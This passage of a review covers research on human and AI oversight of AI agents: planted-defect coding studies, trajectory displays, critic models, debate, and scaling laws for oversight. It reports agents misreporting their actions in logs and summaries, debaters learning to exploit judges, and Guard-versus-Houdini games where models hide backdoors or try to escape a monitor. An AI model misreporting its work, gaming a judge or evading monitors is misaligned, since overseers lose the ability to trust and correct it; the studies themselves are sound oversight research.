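Most people would think of the first two tests, one with overlapping classes and one without, and the defective code passes both. The fault appears only with back-to-back classes, which a participant has to think of testing separately. One of the 12 participants who encountered this defect found and fixed it.

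A defect in a billing task was much easier, and 9 of 12 participants resolved it. The function was supposed to add up each member's charges, but the planted defect made it ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a $50 charge followed by a $50 refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero and the code returns $50, but testing a cancelled charge would not. Refunds are one of the three kinds of entry the function is meant to handle, which probably prompted more people to test one.

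Success rates on the other four silent defects ranged from 25% to 50%. Overall, participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects that had a usable result, or 39%. That average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. It would have been higher if all six had resembled the one in the billing task, and lower if they had resembled the one in the timetable task.

### Feeling careful, acting carefully and finding the fault

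Dissanayake and colleagues measured oversight in three ways. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the agent's work, measured by asking participants to rate their confidence and thoroughness from 1 to 5 after each task. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to look for evidence, such as reading the code, returning to the task brief or running tests. Effective oversight, in the narrow sense used for the measurements, means finding and fixing the planted defect.

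Behavioural oversight was nearly universal. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond the compulsory checks, yet 43 defects survived. The published counts show where these 43 attempts failed:

| Where the attempt failed | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
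| Got a result that exposed the defect, but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not fix it | 4 |

More than two-thirds of the failures happened before the participant had tested any specific risk. Participants who did test one usually went on to find and fix the defect. In the 40 tasks with a targeted check, the check exposed the defect in 35, and participants recognised it in 30 and fixed it in 26. They resolved two more defects by other routes. The hardest part was knowing what to test. One participant recalled, "I mostly copied the instructions and asked it to handle edge cases." In a log, a request like this looks like checking, but it leaves the agent to decide what the edge cases are.

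Participants were usually confident even when they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they succeeded. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 for resolved defects and 4.12 for missed ones, and the gap in the second round was nearly as small. A manager would therefore learn very little from asking programmers how sure they are.

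Asking programmers how thoroughly they had checked would be slightly more useful. On average, they rated their thoroughness 4.14 for defects they resolved and 3.49 for defects they missed. Of the 16 who resolved one silent defect and missed the other, ten rated themselves more thorough on the one they resolved. But people use the scale differently, so a rating is informative mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings.

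A larger experiment found the same unwarranted confidence. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are statements in a program about what should be true when it runs. The programmers caught 49% of the incorrect assertions and wrongly rejected 26% of the correct ones. They were similarly confident in their judgments of correct and incorrect assertions. Adding plain-language explanations did not help overall.

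Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Some of the extra time is a result of finding the defect, since participants then had to repair it and test the repair, so the difference doesn't show that making people take longer would nearly double their success. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing on resolved tasks, 62% compared with 43%, which fits with people stopping to read and think. The researchers also recorded eye movements with smart glasses and heart rate with a watch, but neither reliably predicted whether someone would resolve the defect.

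Success rose with programming skill. Beginners resolved 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The beginner and advanced figures each come from only about a dozen tasks, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the trend fits Bainbridge's point that a supervisor needs the skills of the job. Experience with AI agents showed no link with success, although a study of 36 people could easily miss a modest effect. People who delegate to agents every day may be good at getting work out of them but no better than others at judging it.

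### Practice, warnings and small numbers

Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%). They checked no more often in the second round but interpreted the results better. When their tests exposed a defect, they recognised it in 11 of 15 tasks in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. One participant said that failing a task they had felt good about made them suspect a trap, so they checked more thoroughly.

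All participants saw their results between rounds, so the experiment can't separate the effects of feedback and practice. It also can't show how long the improvement would last on the job. A third of the tasks contained a silent defect, so suspicion was often justified, whereas a long run of correct work encourages automation bias. But another participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check serious work more carefully.

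The order of the tasks had a larger apparent effect, but the evidence for it is weaker. When a silent defect came immediately after a visible failure, participants resolved it in 12 of 24 cases. When a correct task came in between, they resolved it in 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people more alert but that the effect fades after a single success.

The group with a correct task in between had only six people. If they had resolved one more defect, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance would be about 14% on a standard test, instead of the 2% reported in the paper. The published figures allow for this, because the overall success rate after a visible failure, 40% of 35 tasks, implies 14 resolved defects, while the two groups add up to 13.

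The size of the drop is another problem for this explanation. If extra alertness had simply worn off, success should have fallen back to about 39%, the rate for participants who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure, but it fell to 9%. Differences between tasks may be partly responsible, although the contrast remained after the researchers adjusted for each task's average difficulty. They call the result suggestive and recommend a larger study that varies the timing of warnings independently.

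### Displays of an agent's steps

If reviewers fail mainly because they don't know where to look, a better display of the agent's steps might help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this idea using Magentic-UI, a system whose agent operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, who checked answers and web tasks rather than code.

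The first study used the system's ordinary display, which lists the plan and every action, with summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only half of those users noticed the estimate. In another task, the user read in the log that the agent had added three items to a food order and believed it, although the browser showed that it had added only two.

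In the second study, the researchers replaced the long list with three kinds of summary, each linked to screenshots. The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions in sequence. The Citation display gave a short written account with links to the supporting evidence. The Specification display listed the requirements for the answer and any assumptions the agent had made, rather than the sequence of actions. For a question about Friday train fares, for example, one requirement would be that the agent had searched for trains on a Friday.

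| Display | Wrong answers recognised | All answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

Each display had its own three questions, so part of the difference may be due to some displays having easier questions. The reasons participants gave for their judgments are more informative. People who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread one page, and a diagram of the plan draws attention to the part that went well.

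For the third study, the researchers combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full trajectory, so that clicking on a requirement led to the relevant text and screenshot. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one, and half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary display and 77.1% with the combined one, a difference too small to be conclusive in a study of this size.

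The averages in the paper imply that participants recognised no more errors with the new display than with the ordinary one, catching 13 of 24 wrong answers with each. The whole improvement came from participants wrongly rejecting two fewer correct answers with the new display. The average time taken to recognise an error fell from 271 to 230 seconds, although the uncertainty range includes no difference. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident on average with the new display (4.8 out of 7) than with the ordinary one (3.6).

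The researchers acknowledge that incorrect ticks in the new display might have contributed to the extra confidence. They prepared the requirement marks by hand but based them on the agent's own record. If the record wrongly listed a requirement as met, the display showed a green tick beside it. The tick made the agent's claim look verified but added no evidence. A commercial version would have to generate the marks automatically, which could introduce further errors.

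Studies of other displays have shown that people find information more easily, but not that they find more faults. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight participants answered 93% of questions about an agent's run correctly with a new interface, compared with 80% using an existing one. But these participants knew from the questions what to look for, whereas most of the unsuccessful programmers in the silent-defect experiment did not.

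In *Vibe-GUIDE*, Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) gave eight developers a live diagram of a project's functions that highlighted what the agent had changed, while eight others had only a chat window. The two groups understood the project about equally well. The group with the diagram reported higher mental demand and less trust in the agent. Lower trust could be useful if it led people to check the right things, but the study did not test whether they could find planted faults.

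### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

An overseer who watches the agent work might notice things that a finished record does not show. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with dark patterns, page designs that push users towards choices they would not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked consent box. Each of 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's browser agent Operator on eight others by watching recordings of it. Participants could pause a recording, let it continue to signal approval, or skip the task if they disagreed with what the agent was doing.

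Supervised runs avoided the manipulation more often than people working alone for 10 of the 16 kinds of dark pattern, equally often for four and less often for two. (The paper's text reports improvement in 14, but its table shows only 10.) Some of the improvement came from the agent itself. In an earlier test without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 kinds and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervised runs avoided the manipulation at least 91% of the time for those 11, but only 25% to 82% of the time for the other five.

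People supervising the agent still did better than people working alone on four of those five. This suggests that a pause at the right moment helps, even though the remaining failures were concentrated there. Each percentage is based on about 11 people, so small differences mean little.

Participants often avoided a manipulation without recognising it. They stopped a task because the agent had done something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Stopping is sensible when continuing would mean an unwanted commitment, but it leaves the task undone, and the person may not know what to fix before trying again.

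Watching also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of cases when they supervised the agent, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the item on the page that the agent had selected. The researchers call this attentional tunnelling. It is a serious weakness in an overseer, whose job is partly to notice what the agent overlooked.

The screen made the problem worse by showing the agent's written plan on one side and its live actions on the other. Eight participants described switching between the two, and they often missed actions as the page changed. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which took attention they needed for examining the page.

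### What an overseer would need to see

An agent's closing summary is a poor place to look for faults. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared agents' reports with the recorded actions in 5,851 real coding sessions. On average, a report referred to about one action in 11. Leaving out most actions is reasonable, since few readers want a list of every file the agent opened, but the share was about the same whether or not the session later needed human correction, so a reader could not use it to tell which sessions had gone wrong. The reports also tended to resemble the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed further from it, so a user who remembers the plan may find the less accurate reports more familiar.

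The entire trajectory would include the missing facts, but the studies of Magentic-UI suggest that people would struggle to find them there. A more promising display would put each requirement next to a case that could prove the work wrong. For the timetable function, it could show classes at 9:00–10:00 and 10:00–11:00, along with the two slots expected and the single slot the code returned. The programmer would then only have to compare two results.

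Participants who ran a test that exposed the defect recognised it in 30 of 35 tasks. This is somewhat encouraging, but they had usually chosen the test and knew what it was for. Someone who receives the same result in a long list might overlook it.

The evidence should also come from the work itself, not from the agent's description of it. For the food order, the display should show the actual cart beside the request. For the aquarium passes, a tick beside "price calculated" would hide the fact that the agent could not find a youth price and estimated one, so the display should state this next to the total.

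A display should make gaps in the checking visible too. "All checks passed; no check covers back-to-back classes" is more useful than "All checks passed." Dissanayake and colleagues propose that future systems highlight untested requirements and clarify what a passing check establishes. In a code-completion experiment cited by Chou and colleagues, highlighting the parts most likely to need editing led to faster and better-targeted edits, but highlighting the parts to which the model had assigned a low probability did not.

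Someone or something still has to choose the cases that reveal an error. If the agent misunderstood the rule about back-to-back classes, its own tests may contain the same misunderstanding. A separate AI reviewer might suggest better cases, but the programmer must still know that the classes should remain separate. None of these experiments tested a display that offers such cases to the programmer, so the effect of one on the catch rate is unknown.

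## Experiments in which AI helps people judge AI

Most programmers who see the right test result can tell that the class-merging function is wrong. Some other work is harder to judge because checking it takes knowledge or time that the overseer doesn't have. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI work they could not judge unaided, usually with help from another AI model.

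These methods are hard to test because scoring them requires someone who knows the right answers, and they are meant for work where the overseer can't find those answers. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test them that became known as sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts do the task with the model but without help from the experts, who only score the result. If the non-experts come close to expert quality, their method might also work where no expert exists.

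### Sandwiching

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment at Anthropic that used exam questions. In one question, a widower sells farmland under a deed that limits later buyers to single-family houses on lots of at least two acres. The answer choices for the type of restriction were an easement, an affirmative covenant, a covenant for quiet enjoyment and a negative covenant.

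A participant gave a chat model the facts, and it answered "restrictive covenant", which was not one of the listed terms. The participant cleared the conversation, had the model define the listed terms one at a time, and asked which would cover a limit on lot size. The model answered "negative covenant". The participant cleared the conversation again, asked the whole question afresh, got the same answer, and correctly chose it. This method doesn't require knowledge of property law, because the evidence is the agreement between separate conversations.

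The experiment had two tasks with five participants each. One used exam questions from many subjects, and the other used questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short to read them in. Each participant answered 100 questions with the model and another 100 without it. The experiment used published answer keys in place of experts.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
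|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best result | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did unaided, which was encouraging for so simple a method. However, the averages exclude one participant from each of the two tasks. These participants scored 84% and 89% unaided, better than the model, so they did not fit the design. Excluding them was reasonable, but the experiment therefore can't show whether the model would have helped or misled a strong overseer. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a real overseer would not.

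Confidence rose more than accuracy. On the exam questions, average confidence went from 54% without the model to 80% with it, while accuracy went from 57% to 75%. The combined vote reached its maximum confidence of 99% on 84 questions, and about 16 of those answers were wrong.

One participant used much the same technique as in the land question when asked which leadership style got the most work out of people in a 1939 experiment. In separate conversations, the model rejected the authoritarian style and favoured the democratic one. The participant chose democratic, but the correct answer was authoritarian. Asking again in a fresh conversation shows when a model is guessing, but it doesn't help when the model is wrong every time.

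### A model that points out faults

A critic model receives a question and an answer, and helps the overseer judge the answer by quoting the parts that look wrong and explaining the problem with each. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained such a model for code and named it CriticGPT.

In one example, a user asked ChatGPT for a function that opens a file only if the file is inside the folder "/safedir". ChatGPT wrote code that checked whether the file's full path started with "/safedir". CriticGPT quoted this line and warned that a user could get around it with a similarly named folder. A file in "/safedir-private" would pass, because its path starts with the same characters. An overseer who had never thought of this could confirm it in a minute. But CriticGPT also objected that the function opened files only for reading, although nobody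 had asked for anything else, so the overseer still has to judge which comments are serious.

To train CriticGPT, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had caught it in review. The contractors also tested each bug on an existing critic and were asked to keep only those it missed at least once in three attempts. They then ranked critiques of the altered code. Because the contractors had planted the bugs, they could check whether a critique had found them. The researchers trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would rank highly.

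CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human reviewers from the same pool. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Raters who did not know the source of each critique preferred CriticGPT's to the human ones more than 80% of the time for planted bugs and 63% of the time for ChatGPT's own errors. The human reviewers wrote fewer comments and sometimes did not know the software library involved.

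CriticGPT also invented faults, much more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more false claims. The researchers could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate critiques, adding a bonus to each one's quality score for every passage it quoted, and choosing the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus raised the catch rate but also led to more false alarms. The researchers did not know what size of bonus would be best for the people using the critiques.

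Some reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. These mixed teams wrote more complete critiques than people alone and invented fewer faults than CriticGPT alone, but their critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's. Reviewers often deleted its comments but less often added their own. Deleting comments can remove false alarms, but the team will probably still miss bugs that CriticGPT misses.

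CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called flawless, most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a person read the critique and reassessed the answer, lowering the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second rater lowered the rating of answers rated flawless by as much only 6% of the time. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and a confident critique may have swayed some raters.

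The test most relevant to an overseer's decision gave the least favorable result. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help them. The researchers had sampled ChatGPT many times to find problems this hard but gave the critic only one attempt per solution, and it could not spot the bugs. More attempts might have helped, but the researchers did not study this in any depth.

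### Two models arguing before a judge

A critique can be wrong, so it may need to be criticised too. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018, a second model does this. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge decides between them. The hope is that defending a falsehood against a skilled opponent is harder than defending the truth, so the judge can pick the right side even if it could not find the answer alone.

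*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate about American policy on supersonic aviation in the 1970s. One model correctly argues that the policy limited an existing market, while the other argues that it concerned only exploratory research. A judge who believes that supersonic aircraft never existed will lean towards the second claim. Each model writes three short arguments, and from the second round on it can answer its opponent. The first model can point to supersonic airliners that carried passengers, and its opponent then has to explain them away. After reading the exchange, the judge chooses again.

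The best-known positive result came from a reading test in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The debaters could read and quote from a science-fiction story that the judge could not see, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. For comparison, the researchers used consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer while the judge questions it. The assigned answer was wrong half the time.

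| | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The rise from 60% to 88% is an overestimate of what debate adds, because the unaided judges were guessing about a story they had never seen. Consultancy is a fairer comparison, and people were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The researchers kept 21 of their 30 recruits, choosing those who agreed with one another and explained their decisions well, so the judges were better than average.

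Judges were also less confident when they were more likely to be wrong. When the researchers discarded decisions made with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and judges got 94% of those right. A company could use judges' confidence to decide which cases need a second look. Letting judges ask questions during the debate made no difference to accuracy.

In tests with model judges, Khan and colleagues made the arguing models more persuasive by generating several arguments and picking the one most likely to convince a judge. The judges' accuracy rose in debate but fell in consultancy, where nobody contradicts a persuasive consultant with a wrong answer. This is the experiment's best evidence for having an opponent, although it comes from a single reading task.

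The results depended heavily on the verified quotations, because without them, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, a debater could make up a version of the story in which its answer was right. The models also differed from the judges only in what they could read, whereas an overseer of advanced AI may be unable to follow its reasoning even with all the facts.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested that wider case at Google DeepMind in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They used weaker models in place of human judges on nine tasks of 128 questions each, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task. When only the debaters could read the source text, judges also did better with debate than when answering alone, but not better than judges who could read the text. On tasks where judges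 and debaters had the same information, debate had little or no advantage over answering alone.

Kenton and colleagues consider ordinary consultancy a weak baseline, because a real assistant would not argue for the wrong answer half the time. They therefore let the model choose which answer to defend. Judges were equally convinced by a lone consultant whether its chosen answer was right or wrong. When a second model argued the other side, judges accepted correct choices slightly less often but rejected incorrect ones much more often. That could be worthwhile for an overseer who mainly worries about confident mistakes.

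### Human judges with newer models

Carro and colleagues tested debate with 507 people, each of whom judged one case on a scientific or technical topic outside common knowledge. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, without any source text that the judges couldn't see. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% afterwards. In consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The rise is statistically significant, but the percentages are consistent with 92 judges giving 38 correct answers at first and 53 at the end, and 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. The judges in the debate group also happened to start about ten percentage points lower than those in the consultancy group. Their final answers were correct about nine points more often, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of this size. The result is stronger evidence that debate corrects people who start out wrong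 than that it gets reliable answers from them.

Weighted voting among several judges did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. The researchers also tested whether people had learned anything beyond the claim under debate. After the exchange on supersonic policy, for example, they might ask whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. The researchers count the change from 50.6% to 58.4% as a benefit that carried over to related questions, but chance alone could easily have produced it.

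Results were mixed for weaker AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a change just short of statistical significance. The paper's title contrasts people who correct themselves with models that do not, which is fair as a description of improvement. But even after its drop, Claude Sonnet 4 was right much more often than the human judges, which would also matter to a company choosing a judge.

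*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study, found a similar difference when people and models judged debates on disputed claims about COVID-19. People reached 70.1% accuracy, and models instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

For daily use, the more important comparison is with asking a good model freely. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which people judged answers either with extra assistance or by consulting the model freely, and the extra assistance gave no overall advantage. Its authors knew of no published test in which a scalable oversight method had beaten free consultation with a modern frontier model when people were the judges. Carro and colleagues did not provide one, since their consultant also had to defend an assigned answer. Bowman and colleagues tried essentially this kind of free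 consultation in 2022, as a starting point for better methods.

Some researchers now use debate to train models instead of helping a person decide. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weak model judges a debate, and its verdict is used as the reward for training a stronger model. Carro and colleagues cite another experiment from 2026 in which this kind of training improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit their judge's weaknesses. Khan and colleagues had found that persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but they had only selected among ready-made arguments, whereas training rewards any argument that wins, including one that tricks the judge.

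### Mistakes that judge and judged have in common

AI models can be faster, cheaper and often more accurate than people at judging other models, but they work best as judges when they make different mistakes from the models they judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. They did so more often if they had the same developer or underlying architecture, and also if both were accurate, so a company can't avoid the problem just by picking the two best models.

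*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. The difficulty of the questions does not explain much of the trend, because the models were only slightly more alike on harder questions. Difficulty would have explained more if the hard questions that better models still get wrong each had one especially tempting wrong answer. The paper also warns of affinity bias, in which an AI judge favours answers from models that resemble it.

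Adding judges helps less when they make the same mistakes, as happened with the testers and the classifier in Anthropic's permission experiment. If three judges each miss 20% of faults independently, 0.8% of faults get past all three. If half of each judge's misses are faults that all three overlook, about 10% get past them, and a fourth judge who overlooks the same faults would hardly reduce that.

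Debate has a similar problem when the same model argues both sides, as in the tests with human judges by Khan and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues. If the model holds a false belief, the copy assigned to the correct answer may argue badly for that answer. Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges got wrong and found that the most common cause was a weak argument from the debater with the correct answer, usually because it had picked poor quotations. That doesn't prove a shared false belief, but it shows how much the judge depends on the honest debater's competence.

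These studies measured agreement on multiple-choice questions, and agreement rates may differ for long pieces of work. Before relying on an AI judge, an organisation could test it on known failures of the model it will supervise and count how many it recognises, because accuracy on a general test would not show this.

### Oversight as a contest between rated players

Even a judge with independent mistakes may be too weak for the system it supervises. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) try to calculate how the chance of successful oversight changes as the gap in capability between the two grows. They treat oversight as a game between two AI models, a Guard that oversees and a Houdini that tries to get past it.

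The calculation uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the Guard has rating E_G and the Houdini E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Engels and colleagues had many models play each other and gave every model two ratings per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. A Guard with the same rating as its Houdini opponent wins 50% of the time. A Guard 100 points behind wins 36% of the time, and one 400 points behind wins 9%.

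They then related these ratings to general capability, for which they used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote. If g is a model's general score, its rating in a particular game follows three stages:

- Below a threshold g₁, the rating stays flat at E₁, because the model can't play the game at all. A toddler who gets a little cleverer still loses every game of chess.
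- Between g₁ and a second threshold g₂, the rating rises in a straight line, E₁ + α(g − g₁). The slope α is the number of game points gained for each point of general capability.
- Above g₂ the rating is flat again, because nothing remains to improve. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw.

The researchers found this pattern in a simple counting game, with some deviations among the weaker models. They then applied the idea to four games that resemble oversight. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one secret killer. In Debate, a judge chooses between two debaters. In Backdoor Code, one player, the Guard, inspects a program in which the other, the Houdini, has tried to hide a malicious fault. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates and decides who won.

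| Game | Effect of greater general capability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judges improve, debaters do not | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdinis improve, Guards barely | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guards improve, Houdinis barely | 9.4% |

The 51.7% for debate is the highest result in the table, but it is still poor, because a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis were better at writing a hidden fault that worked, but their working faults were no harder for Guards to spot than those of weaker Houdinis.

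The success estimates assume that people may pass oversight up a chain of models, which the paper calls nested scalable oversight. A trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one. If the check succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and checks the next. Every step has to succeed, and the researchers choose the number of steps that gives the best chance of this.

In one of the paper's illustrations, the final Houdini is 500 points above the first Guard in general capability and 300 points above it in the game, and both slopes are 1. If the first Guard checks the final Houdini directly, oversight succeeds with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(300/400)), or 15.1%.

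One model can be added in the middle, 250 general points above the Guard. Because the slope is 1, its Houdini rating is 250 points below the final model's, or 50 points above the first Guard's rating. The Guard's chance of winning against it is 42.9%. If the Guard wins, the middle model becomes the next Guard, with a rating 250 points above the first. The final Houdini is rated 300 points above the first Guard, so the gap is again 50 points and the chance is again 42.9%. The probability that both checks succeed is 0.429 × 0.429, or 18.4%.

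With a general gap G, a game gap D, slopes of 1 and n equal steps, the formula is

p(n) = [1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400)]^(−n)

Three steps succeed 16.4% of the time, so two are best in this example, but even two fail more than four times in five. Adding steps makes each check easier but also adds another chance to fail. According to the calculations, a single check is best when Houdinis have the advantage at equal general capability.

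These results depend on several assumptions. The formula multiplies the chances as though the steps were independent, and the researchers acknowledge that dependence could make the errors better or worse. It also assumes that a model that loses one game is safe enough to guard the next, although catching a backdoor that a model planted would not by itself make that model trustworthy. The Houdinis misbehaved because they were instructed to, and a model with its own reasons to evade oversight might act differently.

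Another weakness is that the estimates assume the straight lines continue beyond the data without flattening. The models in the study scored between 1103 and 1377 on Chatbot Arena, a spread of 274 points, so the researchers could not have observed a gap of 400. The exact percentages therefore deserve little confidence. The large differences between the four games seem more reliable, and they mean that an organisation would have to measure the slopes for its own oversight task instead of borrowing them from debate.

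In the model, risk also adds up quickly when people rely on such a chain repeatedly. If each use has a 1% chance of failing and any failure is permanent, the chance that people are still in control falls to one half after 69 uses.

### From quizzes to daily work

In nearly all these experiments, the overseer knew that something was wrong or that one of a few listed answers was right. A person supervising an agent sees a single piece of work, which is usually fine, and must decide whether to look for a fault at all. CriticGPT's main tests used code with known bugs, so they could not measure how often it would report bugs in sound code. That rate matters because false alarms can outnumber correct flags when faults are rare, as they did in the hypothetical fleet of 1,000 agents.

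The work being reviewed was also short. CriticGPT reviewed single blocks of code, and McAleese and colleagues caution that it did not have to deal with several files or move around a project. Human reviewers still took about 50 minutes per block. Someone giving each of five agents five minutes of attention could not work this way, and none of the experiments measured how well AI help works at that pace.

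A judge of real work would also need evidence known to be genuine, like the verified quotations. For a coding agent, that could be the output of a test run by a separate program, or the contents of a changed file. Such evidence would be harder to find for an agent that gives advice or negotiates by email, where no source text settles who is right. The studies of debate without a source text suggest that debate may help the judge only a little in such cases.

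A convincing test would follow people doing their ordinary work for weeks. Researchers could plant harmless faults in a small share of an agent's changes, then give some people a critic or a debate and let others consult a good model freely. They would count the faults each group caught, the sound changes it rejected and the time it took. McAleese and colleagues noted in 2024 that few long-term studies had tracked such help in production. Companies that already use AI monitors to read their agents' records, as OpenAI does, are in the best position to run such a test, because they have the real work and the people responsible for it.

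## How developers steer and correct coding agents in real sessions

Developers steer coding agents with short messages and a key that stops them. Few have a trained critic or a debate to consult while the agent works. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects almost 18,000 sessions that developers chose to log in public projects. In one, a user asked for an update to a README, the file that introduces a software project, and the agent started running installation commands. The user interrupted and repeated the request word for word.

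Logs of ordinary work show how often people step in on their own projects, but they are much less useful for identifying when somebody should have stepped in and didn't.

### Automatic approval and interruption

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

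Most turns leave little time to interrupt, because the median lasts about 45 seconds. The growth was in the longest turns, where the 99.9th percentile (exceeded by one turn in a thousand) rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth even when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks users' growing trust and ambition contributed to it. Anthropic suggests the later fall came from a doubled user base and a return from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work. Baumann and colleagues measured 55 minutes at the same percentile between January and September 2026, in a much smaller group of early adopters.

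### Supervising by exception, or no longer looking

Anthropic interprets the two rising rates as a change of method. New users check each action before it runs and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The technology news site The Decoder reported instead that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions fit the numbers, since interruptions nearly doubled but about 91% of experienced users' turns still ran without one.

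These averages can't separate close supervision from neglect, because they don't show which sessions people interrupted. Suppose experienced users approve actions automatically in 40% of their turns and manually in the other 60%. Two very different habits would give the same overall rate:

| Hypothetical habit | Interrupted turns, automatic approval | Interrupted turns, manual approval | Overall |
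|---|---|---|---|
| Watches the agent most closely when it runs freely | 15% | 5% | 9% |
| Ignores the agent when it runs freely | 0% | 15% | 9% |

People also interrupt for many reasons. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Others interrupted because they already had the help they needed or wanted to take the next step themselves. An interruption therefore shows that the user was present, but it often doesn't mean they had found a fault.

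The most experienced group also used the agent unusually often. The figures for automatic approval cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These users may have trusted the agent more from the start. In a later Anthropic study, average use of Claude Code was 20 hours a week, which is too long for anyone to watch closely throughout.

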